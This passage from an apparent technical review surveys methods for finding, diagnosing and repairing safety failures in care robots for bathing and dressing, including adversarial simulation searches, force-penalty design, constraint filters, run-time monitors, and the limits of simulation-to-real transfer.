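This gives 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. But the paper's text gives 0.62 for the 1 kg object, so anyone using the border as an operating limit should recalculate it.

In a bed bath, the conditions might be the gap between the forearm and the bed rail and how fast the person pulls away. The same method could be used to find how narrow the gap has to be before the robot clamps the arm in half of its attempts. But the more important border for a patient is where clamping rises from one wash in 10,000 to one in 1,000, which is deep inside the region that ROBOGATE labels safe because success there exceeds 70%.

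The bins can also hide failures caused by a combination of conditions. A stiff elbow and a high mattress might each be harmless alone but dangerous together, and a success rate averaged over all mattresses would barely show the danger. ROBOGATE treats any contact with something other than the target as a collision, so a care version would need force limits for each part of the body. Kim's tests involved no simulated person and no real robot.

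### Changing shapes and moving obstacles

Robots can fail because of the objects they handle as well as the way people move. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), Goel, Wang and colleagues search for object shapes that make a policy fail. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.

The method starts with an object that the robot handles well. A person, or an AI model for images and text, picks which points on the object's surface to move and which to hold still. The program then creates slightly deformed versions of the object, tests each one in simulation and keeps those that lower the robot's success rate most. It repeats the process on these.

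On 22 household objects, the search reduced grasp success by an average of 76% relative to the original shape. When the search was limited in how far it could move the points, the reduction was still 58%. Much of the reduction did not depend on the search, since randomly deforming the same points reduced success by 65%.

The strongest evidence comes from tests on real robots. The team 3D-printed some of the shapes and ran 40 trials with each plug and 20 with each grasped object.

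| Object | Success, original shape | Success, altered shape |
|---|---|---|
| Plug, first altered shape | 90% | 22.5% |
| Plug, second altered shape | 90% | 55% |
| Mustard bottle | 80% | 30% |
| Screwdriver | 90% | 35% |

For the plugs, the simulator had predicted 25% and 45%, which is close for a task with millimetre tolerances. The team then retrained the plug policy in simulation, separately for each altered shape. On the real robot, success rose to 90% with the first shape and 82.5% with the second. The two retrained policies scored 85% and 95% with the original plug, so retraining had not clearly worsened performance on the original task.

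These results show that a simulated search can find contact failures that also occur in reality, though the plugs were rigid and their exact shape was known. A care team could use the method directly on spoons, cups and handles. The team could also deform a simulated hand to imitate swelling or a missing finger. Because the search needs only a number from the simulator, it could maximise peak force instead of task failure. It could not find a failure caused by soft skin folding under a washcloth unless the simulator modelled the skin. The method also doesn't explain why a shape makes the robot fail, so someone has to work that out by watching.

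In *RedVLA* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues move a hazardous object into the robot's way instead of changing the shapes. After each rollout, their program finds where the gripper came closest to the object and shifts the object towards that point. Within 10 rounds, this caused unsafe behaviour in an average of 92.1% of trials across five robot models. The rate for a sixth, weaker model was 64.9%.

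The hazards in that study were damage to objects, the robot or the surroundings, and the misuse of dangerous items. Its scenes contained no human body. The same procedure could move a simulated patient's free hand towards the path of a washcloth. This would quickly show whether the robot avoids the hand, but a high score would not mean that patients often put a hand there.

### Staging a risky scene on video

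Building a detailed simulated bedroom takes time. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tried to avoid this in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025). They adapted Veo, a video-generation model, to predict what a two-armed robot's four cameras would show after each movement. The robot's control policy uses the predicted images to choose its next movements, and Veo then generates the images that follow.

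A tester can change the scene by editing its first image. The team used an image editor to add hazards, and another AI model kept only the scenes where the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block. When the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!", it moved its gripper to the block and touched the hand. The team rebuilt the scene with real props, and the real robot did the same.

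They also compared the videos with more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies on five tabletop tasks. Veo ranked the policies accurately, but its predicted success rates were too low. For one policy, the team changed the background, added small or large distracting objects, or replaced the object the robot had to pick up. Predicted and real success rates under these changes had a correlation of 0.86.

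A second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, was 0.06. For each condition, it takes the largest real difference in success rate from any other condition that the prediction ranked in the wrong order, then averages these values. Zero would mean every pair was in the right order, so a value of 0.06 means the ranking was nearly correct. But both measures rest on very few conditions. If the correlation covers only the four kinds of change, one at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in seven.

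The hand scene is the most relevant result for care, but video can show only that the robot touched someone, not whether it pressed with 2 newtons or 60. The team say contact remains difficult for the model, especially with small objects, and in one video a new object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of models that predict the results of a robot's actions, identifies the same gap between predicted contact and what a real robot measures.

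Video testing could therefore find a robot that reaches for the wrong body part or ignores a hand on the bed rail, but it could not check whether the robot stays within a force limit. The episodes also lasted only eight seconds and needed human scorers, so the method cannot yet test a whole bath. A tester could use video to find suspicious scenes, then rebuild them in a physics simulator to calculate the forces.

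### Checking what the search found

A search that rewards failure will also exploit errors in the simulator. If two surfaces overlap by mistake and the physics engine pushes them apart with 500 newtons, a simulated person trained to maximise force will learn to repeat the overlap.

Such errors occur even without a search. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), Zhou, Wu and colleagues tested more than ten robot models on five benchmarks. The robot often placed an object correctly, but the simulator then threw it out again. The benchmarks' scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. The team's auditing program flags any object that starts to move faster than gravity or the robot's contact can explain. It then replays the trial exactly and reruns it with one physics engine setting changed.

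Testers should rerun every serious failure that a search finds, using a shorter time step. If the failure disappears, it was probably never real. Repeating it in a second simulator is a harder test, but a different result can be difficult to interpret. One robot model in Kim's study succeeded in 97.65% of trials in one simulator and in none of 68 in another. Kim attributes the drop to the change of simulator, but the objects, camera views and layouts also differed.

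Finding a real failure doesn't show how often it would happen. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) distinguishes finding individual failures from estimating how probable failure is, and notes that searches for individual failures usually cover only some of the possible ones. RIGID's naturalness score doesn't measure frequency either, because a movement can look natural and still happen only once a year.

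Importance sampling can provide the estimate if testers know how often people make the movement. They simulate the dangerous movement more often than it really happens, then give each failure a smaller weight to compensate:

failure rate = (sum of the weights of the failed rollouts) / (number of rollouts)

weight = real frequency of the movement / simulated frequency

Suppose patients pull an arm away in 1% of washes, and a tester makes the simulated person do it in half of 1,000 rollouts. The robot clamps the arm in 25 of those 500 rollouts and in none of the others. Each failure is weighted by 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 1 in 2,000 washes. It would take about 50,000 random rollouts to produce 25 failures.

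The 1% figure for how often patients pull away has to come from watching real patients. If they actually pull away in 5% of washes, the same 25 failures mean that the robot clamps an arm in one of every 400 washes.

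## Changing the control policy after a failure is found

Suppose a search shows that a washing robot clamps the forearm against the bed rail in one of every 400 washes. A developer could retrain the policy with a heavier penalty on force, but the robot might then hardly wash at all. It might also go on clamping arms, if the real cause was a camera that misplaced the rail. A more careful repair has five steps:

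1. **Reproduce the failure.** Restore the same body, pose and starting position, and check that the robot clamps the arm again.
2. **Find the cause.** Change one thing at a time. If the clamp disappears when the policy receives the true position of the rail, the camera is the likely cause. If it disappears when the person holds still, the policy probably never learned to cope with that movement.
3. **Choose the part to change.** This could be the simulated person, the reward, the policy's inputs or something outside the policy, such as the stiffness of the robot's arm.
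4. **Retrain**, if the change affects the policy.
5. **Rerun the tests.** The new policy has to pass the failed case, the tests that the old policy passed, and some tests that nobody used during the repair.

Robots can do part of this themselves. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) describes earlier systems that test possible causes of a failure against a model of the task, then correct the model to make the failure less likely.

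Each cause calls for a different repair:

| Cause | A sign that points to it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong body model | Only some body sizes or joint ranges trigger the failure | Vary those properties more widely in training |
| Unseen movement | The failure disappears when the person holds still | Add the movement to the training cases |
| Badly weighted reward | The harmful rollouts earn a high reward | Change the force penalty, or set a hard constraint |
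| Missing sense | The failure disappears when the policy receives the true contact force | Add force readings to the inputs |
| Conflicting aims | The robot reaches well but presses too hard, or the reverse | Reward reaching and contact separately |
| Risk that remains | A few failures survive every retraining | Add a run-time monitor or a stop |

*Assistive VR Gym* corrected a wrong body model by randomizing torso height, and RIGID's retraining added movements that were missing from the earlier training. The other repairs, especially the force penalty, are harder to get right.

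### Setting the force penalty

Suppose a policy can learn three ways to wash an arm (the numbers here are invented). It earns points for clean skin and loses w points for each unit of excess force. Excess force is the amount by which the force exceeds 10 newtons, added up over the trial.

| | Stays clear of the arm | Wipes carefully | Presses hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points for clean skin | 0 | 80 | 100 |
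| Excess force | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| Reward, w = 0.05 | 0 | 79 | **90** |
| Reward, w = 0.5 | 0 | **70** | 0 |
| Reward, w = 5 | **0** | −20 | −900 |

Pressing hard scores highest at the lowest weight w because it cleans slightly more skin, while the best policy at the highest weight never touches the person. Careful wiping scores highest only if w is between about 0.11 and 4.

That range depends on the patient. If a stiff arm raises the excess force of a careful wipe from 20 to 150, the range shrinks to between 0.40 and 0.53. A weight of 2 would produce a good wash for the first patient but no wash for the one with the stiff arm.

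*ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured a similar effect with a simulated robot that picks small objects out of a person's open hand. The limit for force on the hand was 50 newtons. With no force term in the reward, the robot exceeded the limit in 52% of rollouts. A force term with a weight of 1 cut this to 13% without slowing the robot down, but a weight of 2 made its movements overly cautious. The best version kept the weight of 2 and added terms for jerky movement and approach speed. It exceeded the limit in 0.2% of rollouts, so whether a force weight is too high can depend on the other terms in the reward.

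The formula may explain why a weight of 1 left so many hard contacts. The robot earns 500 points for reaching the object, plus 50 minus the force F in newtons. Reaching it with a force of 10 newtons therefore earns 540 points, and reaching it with 100 newtons still earns 450. The formula has separate branches for forces above and below the limit, but both simplify to 50 − F, so the robot gets no extra penalty for exceeding the limit.

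Choosing the weights also means judging what is bad for the person. In *Assistive Gym*, Erickson and colleagues used 0.25 for the speed of the tool, 0.05 for high force near the target and 0.01 for force elsewhere on the body. If the simulator counts that last force in newtons, a 25-newton push in the wrong place adds a penalty of 0.25 per step, the same as moving a single arm's tool at half a metre per second.

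Even a well-chosen weight can fail during training. *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that policies trained with a task reward and an impact penalty reliably learned to touch nothing. The robot incurred the penalty as soon as it touched something, long before it earned any reward for the task. A developer could start with a small penalty and raise it once the robot can wash.

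The same paper suggests that the shape of the penalty should ideally follow the probability of damage. For the forearm, the pain curve from the Fraunhofer volunteers could serve as a starting point. It rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point between 5 and 10 newtons, but by about 5 points between 45 and 50. A straight-line penalty would rise equally over both ranges.

Other designs are less strict so that the robot can learn more easily. *GentleHumanoid* (2025) includes a penalty that applies only when the force exceeds the safety margin by more than 10 newtons, to keep the robot from becoming too cautious. The penalty is the same for any larger force, so on its own it gives the robot no reason to prefer a slightly excessive push to a dangerous one. In *Assistax* (2025), a simulated benchmark for assistive robots, the person's preferences about force, speed and repeated contact are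 together limited to a fixed 40% to 50% of the largest possible reward per step. This keeps the preferences from outweighing the task, but a developer might want the penalty for a serious injury to outweigh it.

### Separate rewards for reaching and touching

A robot reaching for an arm should get there without hitting anything. Once it touches the skin, it should give way when the force rises. A single set of weights has to be a compromise between these aims.

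In *Learning Reflexive Behavior for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), the force penalties apply only while the robot is in a compliant mode. Each newton of difference from the intended force adds 0.02 to the penalty, and each newton above the limit adds another 0.02. *CompliantBot* (2026) shifts weight from the task to yielding while someone pushes on the robot, then restores the original weights when the push ends. It gives yielding more weight when the target force is lower. A robot given a low target force for a frail patient would yield sooner and probably finish less of the wash.

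The phases exist in the reward, so the trained policy still has to detect contact by itself, which can be difficult without a force sensor. In the reflex study, the part of the training program that scores the policy's actions receives the true force, but the policy does not and has to rely on its other readings.

### Replacing a weight with a limit

Instead of choosing w, a developer can set a limit d on the force cost and let the training program find the weight. The usual approach, the Lagrangian method, updates the weight λ after each batch of rollouts:

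new λ = max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

The constant η sets the size of each update. With a limit of 50 in the washing example, λ rises as long as the policy presses hard. When λ passes 0.11, careful wiping becomes the better choice and the cost drops to 20, which is below the limit. λ then falls, and pressing hard may become the better choice again, so training can swing back and forth between the two. The limit also usually applies to the average cost over many rollouts, so a policy can meet it despite one dangerous contact among many gentle ones.

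*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues, 2025) used such limits to teach a robot with six wheels and telescopic legs to stand up, which was hard to achieve with hand-set weights. The evidence from contact with people is less favourable. In the comparison by Mulkana and colleagues, policies trained with two constrained methods completed 33% and 56% of the handovers, while the policy trained with the team's own weighted reward completed about 87%. The team had tuned the weights through several versions, which may have given their reward an advantage.

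After training, a filter can enforce a limit at every step. Mulkana's team added such a filter to the real robot. It slows the gripper whenever the gripper's kinetic energy would otherwise exceed 0.30 joules. In 360 handovers with 12 people, the measured force stayed below 10 newtons.

The team claim that this filter guarantees a contact force below 50 newtons, but the force depends on what the robot hits. If tissue of stiffness k absorbs all the energy E, the peak force is √(2kE). At 0.30 joules, the force stays below 50 newtons only if the stiffness is under about 4.2 N/mm. With the ISO stiffness for the chest, 25 N/mm, it would be about 122 newtons. Like a speed limit, an energy limit does little to limit the force when the robot presses slowly.

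### Filtering out movements that pull too hard

Robot-assisted dressing shows how these repairs work together, because one research group repaired the same kind of policy twice. The original policy used only a camera and had learned in simulation to pull sleeves onto people of many shapes, but on real people the sleeve often caught. Simulated cloth tends to be stretchier and more slippery than real cloth, so sleeves had rarely snagged during training.

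A force sensor could detect snags, but the simulator couldn't calculate cloth forces accurately enough to train a policy to use one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, therefore left the policy unchanged and trained a separate force model on real people. The model receives the camera's 3D points, the last five force readings and a proposed movement, and predicts the force at the next step. During dressing, the robot repeats four operations:

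1. It generates a set of possible movements, most of them from the vision policy.
2. The force model predicts the force that each would cause.
3. The robot discards every movement with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons.
4. It makes the remaining movement that the vision policy rates highest.

For example, the vision policy may rank a straight pull, with a predicted force of 8 newtons, above a pull that first lifts the cuff, with a predicted force of 5 newtons. The robot makes the second pull instead. If the predicted force of every movement exceeds the limit, which happened in about 4% of steps, the robot makes the movement with the lowest predicted force.

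In simulation, the team first compared their filter with other repairs. They trained the vision policy in one simulator and tested it in a second, which represented the real world and had different physical settings.

| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average force above the limit | Training trials in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision policy, unchanged | 0.77 | 45.5 | 0 |
| Vision and force, with a force penalty | 0.58 | 7.5 | 7,987 |
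| Correction added to the vision policy, with a force penalty | 0.77 | 24.6 | 8,190 |
| Vision and force, with the Lagrangian method | 0.52 | 4.8 | 8,278 |
| Filter | 0.74 | 2.7 | 225 |

The forces are in the simulator's own units, not newtons. The two penalty methods show the same trade-off as the washing example. One reduced the force but dressed much less of the arm, and the other dressed the arm but still pulled hard. The filter did well on both measures with a small fraction of the training data, although it needed 225 trials for each of four groups of arm poses.

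Sun and colleagues then trained the force model on 264 dressing trials with 11 people and tested the filter on 10 others. In 240 trials comparing three methods, the robot dressed 81% of the arm with the filter and 71% with either of two vision-only versions. The force above the limit averaged 0.09 newtons with the filter, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 for the vision-only versions. In simulation, the filter had slightly reduced how much of the arm the robot dressed. It had the opposite effect on real people, probably because a robot that avoids hard pulls also avoids getting stuck.

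An average can hide brief peaks. In a trial of 100 steps, a single step 9 newtons above the limit would also give an average of 0.09 newtons. The robot stopped if the force exceeded 15 newtons, which limited the size of any peak.

### When the arm moves

Everyone in that study held their arm still. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case, in which someone scratches their head or reaches for a bottle while being dressed.

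The team again trained the policy first in simulation, with still arms, because simulated cloth on a moving arm was unstable and inaccurate. They then used this policy to dress eight people aged 21 to 29, each with three garments and eight arm movements, which produced 192 trials for retraining. The retrained policy receives the force reading directly. Extra layers in its network use the force to adjust how the policy interprets the camera's 3D points, which helps when the sleeve hides the elbow.

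Retraining needs a reward for every step, but no simulator was available to measure how far up the arm the sleeve had moved. An AI model for images and text compared 4,000 pairs of pictures and picked the one in each pair where the person was better dressed. For another 4,000 pairs from the same trials, the program labeled the later picture as better. A reward model was trained on both sets. In a small test with three people, the robot dressed 87% of the arm using this reward model, compared with 77% when the labels came only from timing and 84% when they came only from the AI model. Timing alone is misleading when a sleeve is stuck, because later pictures are no better.

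The team subtracted a force penalty from this reward:

penalty = 0.1 × min(1, F / 8)²

In the recordings, 95% of the forces were below 8 newtons. The penalty in the reward is 0.025 at 4 newtons and 0.1 at 8, but it stays at 0.1 for any greater force, so a pull of 9 newtons gets the same penalty as one of 17. A separate stop at 18 newtons had to limit the stronger pulls.

The policy learned from the recordings alone, without trying out new movements on people. To compare this method with others, the team first repeated the whole process in a second simulator, with simplified moving arms and 204 recorded trials in place of the real ones. The team then tested each method in 1,680 trials.

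| Method | Share of upper arm dressed |
|---|---|
| Vision policy, unchanged | 0.36 |
| Vision policy with the earlier force filter | 0.37 |
| Retrained with vision only | 0.44 |
| Trained only on the 204 recordings | 0.49 |
| Retrained with vision and force | 0.64 |

The filter that worked well on still arms added almost nothing here. It predicts the force of the robot's next movement, but it can't predict where the person will move. A policy with the same inputs but trained only on the recordings did much worse, which supports the original training in simulation.

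The final study had 12 people, aged 21 to 39, and 264 trials. In the 168 trials with the new policy, the robot dressed an average of 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. The two older methods had only 48 trials each. On the same movements and garments, the new policy dressed more of the arm than either. Participants also rated it higher, although its lead over the vision policy in robustness to arm movement was not statistically significant. Hao and colleagues do not report peak forces or how often the 18-newton stop ended a trial, so the study is better evidence of successful dressing than of gentle contact.

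The participants' movements were meant to test the robot against unpredictable behaviour such as tremor and spasms. But the robot makes only about one movement per second. Its policy could adapt to someone who slowly reaches for a phone, but it is much too slow to follow a tremor that shakes the arm five times a second.

### A repair that needed people

Both dressing repairs depended on letting an imperfect robot pull sleeves onto real people, which simulation is meant to prevent. The force model took 264 trials and the retrained policy another 192. In some of the 264, the robot deliberately made random movements, because a model can't learn which movements pull too hard from gentle ones alone.

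The risk was modest because the participants were healthy adults who could ask the robot to stop. Even so, most people in Hao's first study had tired arms by the end, so the team limited the number of trials in the second. A stroke patient might manage only a few trials. Sun's team expect their force model to work for older people if it is trained on data from them, but they would then have to take part in the trials from which the robot learns what goes wrong.

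Better cloth simulation could reduce this need. *Dual-Arm Robot-Assisted Dressing with Differentiable Clothing Simulation* (Liu, Han and Wang, 2026) describes a method fast enough to run while a robot dresses someone, and reports tests on users who moved in different ways. The program recalculates the coat's shape from camera images and uses it to plan the movements of both robot arms. It is fast because its approximations keep the simulated cloth stable over large time steps. It requires values for the coat's mass, stiffness and friction against the person. Such a simulation might eventually provide training cases in which the person's arms move, but someone would first have to check its forces against sensor measurements.

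### Constraints that depend on the room

Some movements are dangerous only in certain surroundings, so no fixed reward can account for the hazards in every bedroom. For instance, a robot can safely carry a wet sponge across a bed, but not over an electrical device.

In *Embodiment Meets Environment* (Wu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), the robot adjusts its constraints to the scene. Cameras map the room, the person, the robot and any tool it holds. Developers define hard constraints in advance, such as a minimum distance from the person. A language model uses the map and the user's preferences to add soft constraints, such as not blocking the view of the television.

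A filter then changes each movement as little as possible to satisfy them. For a minimum distance, it uses

h = distance to the person − minimum distance

approach speed ≤ α × h

With a minimum distance of 10 cm and an illustrative α of 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.8 m/s from 50 cm away, at up to 0.2 m/s from 20 cm, and not at all from 10 cm. The filter may break a soft constraint and incur a penalty, but it may not break a hard one. It also limits how much it can change the original movement. If that movement is bad enough, there may be no correction that stays within this limit and satisfies the hard constraint. The robot then needs another safe action, such as stopping.

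The team tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of which had equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. In bed bathing, which gave the worst results, the robot satisfied all its constraints 65.9% of the time, compared with 43.7% for a fixed set of constraints and 41.6% with none. Even with perfect knowledge of the room, it reached only 73.5%. The paper's text gives a range of 82.8% to 96.1% across all scenarios, but that range leaves out both bathing scenarios in the paper's table. The figures combine hard and soft constraints, so a violation might be anything from a blocked view to a near collision.

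These constraints cover distance, direction, speed and places to avoid, but not force. A minimum distance can't apply to the washcloth, which has to touch the person. For tasks with contact, Wu and colleagues switch to a controller that yields to force and add an emergency stop. They tested the system on real people only for feeding and meal preparation, with five young adults in each scenario, so its safety during a real wash is unknown.

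The language model can also miss constraints. Even with a perfect map, it found about 90% of those that human reviewers had listed for bathing. A developer who knows that a rule is vital should therefore make it a hard constraint.

### Watching for failure during the task

Some risk remains even after all other repairs, so a run-time monitor can look for signs of trouble while the robot works. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) explains that monitoring works for large, complicated policies that no one can check mathematically, but gives weaker guarantees than mathematical checking.

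A monitor doesn't always need examples of failure. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, checks for erratic behaviour, in which the policy's latest plan contradicts the one it made a moment earlier, and for a lack of progress, which an AI model judges from images. A dressing robot that keeps changing direction at the elbow might trigger the first alarm, and one that pulls steadily on a stuck sleeve might trigger the second. Agia also traces failures to the human demonstrations that most influenced them, so that developers can remove bad examples before retraining.

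*ReAP* (2026) instead learns from both successful and failed trials, and checks each proposed set of movements before the robot carries it out. The check added 14 milliseconds to each decision. On three real tasks, including folding cloth, the check had a balanced accuracy of 0.80, which is the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it let pass.

That level of accuracy would cause many false alarms in care. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 washes go wrong, and a monitor catches 80% of the failures and correctly passes 80% of the good washes. It would catch 8 of the 10 failures but also raise an alarm in 198 good washes, so 96% of its alarms would be false. If every alarm ended the wash, the robot would abandon a fifth of its good washes. A gentler response, such as slowing down or reducing the pressure, makes more sense for an uncertain alarm. In the ReAP trials, the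 alarms did not change the robot's behavior, so the results show how well the monitor predicts failure but not whether it prevents harm.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, notes that detection alone can't prevent harm and that a safe stop doesn't ensure the robot can finish the task. Recovery therefore needs its own tests. Rafiq and colleagues had their dressing robot try to free snagged sleeves without help by pulling back and adjusting its path. It cleared 20 of 23 severe snags, in 7.4 seconds on average, about as fast as with the participant's help. It gave up on the other three after repeated attempts. A robot that can clear most snags alone would be valuable to someone whose other hand is too weak to help.

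Studies differ on when to stop the robot. The two vision-based dressing studies stopped it at 15 and 18 newtons, while Rafiq's team let the force reach 35. The survey also warns that one fault can disable several safeguards at once. If the policy, the monitor and the stop all depend on one wrist sensor that reads low, none of them will detect a hard pull. Testers should inject that fault in simulation and check that something else still stops the robot.

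### Overfitting to known failures

Repeated repairs can teach a policy to pass particular tests without making it safer. If a robot clamps a person's arm when they turn their elbow outwards by 30 degrees, a developer can retrain it on that movement until it stops clamping. The retrained policy would pass the original test whether it had learned to give a moving arm more room or only to avoid one spot beside the rail.

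A held-out test uses cases that played no part in the repair. It should hold out whole people, garments or movements. If testers record 100 variations of the same elbow movement, retrain on 80 and test on the other 20, the test cases will be almost identical to the training cases. A better test would use a different movement that also brings the arm close to the rail, such as reaching for a blanket.

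The dressing studies show how much performance can change on new cases:

| What was new in the test | Familiar cases | New cases |
|---|---|---|
| People (average error of the force model) | 0.006 N | 0.048 N |
| Cloth elasticity, simulated (average force above the limit) | 2.2 units | 4.1 units |
| Body size, simulated (share of upper arm dressed) | 0.71 | 0.61 to 0.63 |

The force model's error was almost eight times as large with new people, but still tiny compared with the 5.4-newton limit. With new elasticities, the excess force nearly doubled but remained below the 38.8 units measured without the filter. The repair generalized in all three cases, but results from the familiar cases alone would have exaggerated its benefit.

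For the final study, Hao's team bought two new garments with long, narrow sleeves that didn't stretch. Four of the seven arm movements were also new according to the paper's main text, or three according to its appendix. In this harder test, the robot dressed only 40% of the upper arm when people lowered their arm, compared with 73% to 87% for the other movements.

The team suggest two causes. The sleeve hides a lowered arm from the camera, and people pulled hard against the narrow sleeve, which they had rarely needed to do with the looser or stretchier garments in the training trials. The next repair could start by testing the robot with a loose sleeve. If it still fails, the hidden arm is probably the cause, and a second camera might help. If it succeeds, the policy probably needs practice with tight sleeves.

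A held-out test loses its value if developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes. They should save one set of cases for a single final test. They should also search again after each repair, because the new policy may fail on different movements than the old one did.

The 3/n rule applies to reruns too. If the robot clamped the arm in 5% of rollouts with a certain movement before the policy change, it takes about 60 reruns without clamping just to show that the rate has fallen.

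To find faults that a policy change introduces, testers can run the old and new policies from the same starting positions. Suppose the new policy fixes 40 failures in 1,000 rollouts but fails in 12 that the old one completed. The success rate has improved, but the robot has become more dangerous if the old failures were missed patches of skin and the new ones are clamped arms.

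## How far simulated results hold for real bodies, and the steps to a first patient

A washing policy that passes every held-out test has still been tested only on simulated people. The simulation can mislead developers by producing failures that don't happen with real people (false alarms) or by not producing failures that do (missed failures).

*X2Real* reports an apparent false alarm, in which one policy put a pair of glasses on a wooden shelf in 70% of real trials but in none of the simulated ones. False alarms waste time, and a developer who believes one may retrain a sound policy until it is too cautious to wash anyone. But people can review the failure in the recordings and run a few trials with a manikin to check whether it is real.

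When a simulation misses a failure, researchers have no result to question. For example, Miller and colleagues fixed the wheelchair to the floor, so it could never tip over in simulation.

### Why a high score says little about missed failures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a washing robot fails in 10% of washes in ways the simulator can reproduce, and in another 2% in ways it can't, such as when a cloth sticks to damp skin. The developers then fix nearly all the failures found in simulation.

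| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Failures the simulator can reproduce | 10% | 0.1% |
| Failures it can't reproduce | 2% | 2% |
| Success in simulation | 90% | 99.9% |
| Success with real people | 88% | 97.9% |

The repair is worth making because it raises the real success rate by almost ten points. But the simulator could reproduce 83% of the real failures before the repair, and it can reproduce only about 5% of those that remain. A simulated success rate of 99.9% is therefore no evidence about the 2% of real attempts that still fail, even after a million more rollouts.

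### The same policies in simulation and reality

The clearest evidence on missed failures comes from a robot arm that handles household objects. *MANIGUARD* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on two tasks, both in simulation and on a physical arm. In one task, the robot had to take an object out of crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. In the other, it had to open a drawer and keep the drawer's path clear.

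The team ran each policy in a familiar scene and in changed ones, where the target looked different or the objects had moved. They tested 12 combinations of policy, task and condition, each with 30 simulated and 30 real trials. Simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For the rate of safety violations, the correlation was 0.09, which is almost no relationship.

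These are the pooled counts for the tableware task:

| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene: task completed | 57 of 90 | 50 of 90 |
| Familiar scene: safety rule broken | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Changed scenes: task completed | 41 of 90 | 49 of 90 |
| Changed scenes: safety rule broken | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |

In the changed scenes, the real robot completed the task more often than the simulated one, but it broke a safety rule in 28 of its 49 successes. A tester who compared only success rates would have missed these violations. Over both conditions, 180 simulated trials without a violation would put the violation rate below about 1.7%, but the real rate was 32%. More simulation wouldn't have helped, because in the study's main simulated test, four retrained policies completed 3,300 rollouts of such tasks without a violation.

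Differences in method may explain part of the gap between 0 and 57 violations, but are unlikely to explain all of it. The real scenes only roughly matched the simulated ones, and a human operator judged the real trials, while a program judged the simulated ones.

The simulated and real totals were much closer on the drawer task, where the robots broke a rule in 46 of 180 simulated trials and 66 of 180 real ones. But the violations often came from different policies and scenes. In the changed scenes, one policy had 4 violations in 30 simulated trials and 19 in the real ones, while another had 9 in simulation and 4 in the real trials. In both settings, robots knocked over an object on the way to the drawer. Simulation was therefore useful for finding out what could go wrong in this task, but not for estimating how often.

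Success rates are easier to predict, although simulators can overestimate or underestimate them. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) ran five policies on a low-cost arm and in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a particular real setup. The twin ranked all five correctly but overestimated their success by 9 to 31 percentage points. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was 7 to 14 points too low for nearly every policy tested. No general correction would fit both, so each team has to measure the gap for its own simulator.

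Even if a simulator ranks policies correctly at first, its ranking may not match later trials. Hickok describes a retest of SIMPLER, an established simulator for comparing policies, in which the simulator's ranking agreed only weakly with new trials on real robots.

There is less evidence for care tasks. In Wang and colleagues' bathing and scratching trials, simulation overestimated task completion by 6 and 13 points, but those figures do not measure how hard the robot pressed. The results in *Bodies Uncovered* (2021) are encouraging. A robot pulled a blanket off chosen parts of a manikin in a hospital bed, and its main failure in 12 real trials was exposing most of the upper body when it should have uncovered only the left arm. The same policy had made this mistake in simulation with similar poses.

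Before any trials with people, researchers can use a second simulator as a stand-in for reality, as Hao and colleagues and Sun and colleagues did to test their dressing policies. This reveals when a policy depends on the quirks of one physics engine, but not when it would fail for a reason missing from both simulators. If neither models fragile skin, for example, their agreement on skin damage is meaningless.

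### Combining many simulated trials with a few real ones

Simulated trials are cheap but may be biased, while real trials are unbiased but scarce. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines them. Researchers run some situations both in simulation and in reality, use these pairs to measure the simulator's average error, and correct the large simulated sample by that amount:

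estimated real failure rate = simulated failure rate + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a washing robot fails in 5% of 10,000 simulated washes. In 100 further situations, each tested both in simulation and in reality, it fails in 12% of the real washes and 6% of the simulated ones. The simulator underestimates the failure rate in these situations by 12 − 6 = 6 percentage points, so the estimated real failure rate is 5 + 6 = 11%.

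The uncertainty depends on whether the real and simulated failures happen in the same situations. The table shows three ways to get 12 real and 6 simulated failures in 100 pairs, with an approximate 95% range for each.

| Failed in both | Failed only in reality | Failed only in simulation | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 11% | 6% to 16% |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 11% | 5% to 17% |
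| 0 | 12 | 6 | 11% | 3% to 19% |

The 100 real washes alone would give an estimate of 12%, with a range of about 6% to 18%. Adding the 10,000 simulated washes narrows that range noticeably only if the robot fails in the same situations in simulation as in reality. If it fails in different situations, the simulated washes make the estimate less certain. With only 25 pairs and the same proportions, each range would be about twice as wide.

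*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to robot arms that pick up objects. The study used 60 pairs and hundreds of extra simulated trials, and scored each trial from 0 to 1 to give credit for partial success.

| Test | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained to pick up a tomato, tested on many objects | 0.72 | Over 25% |
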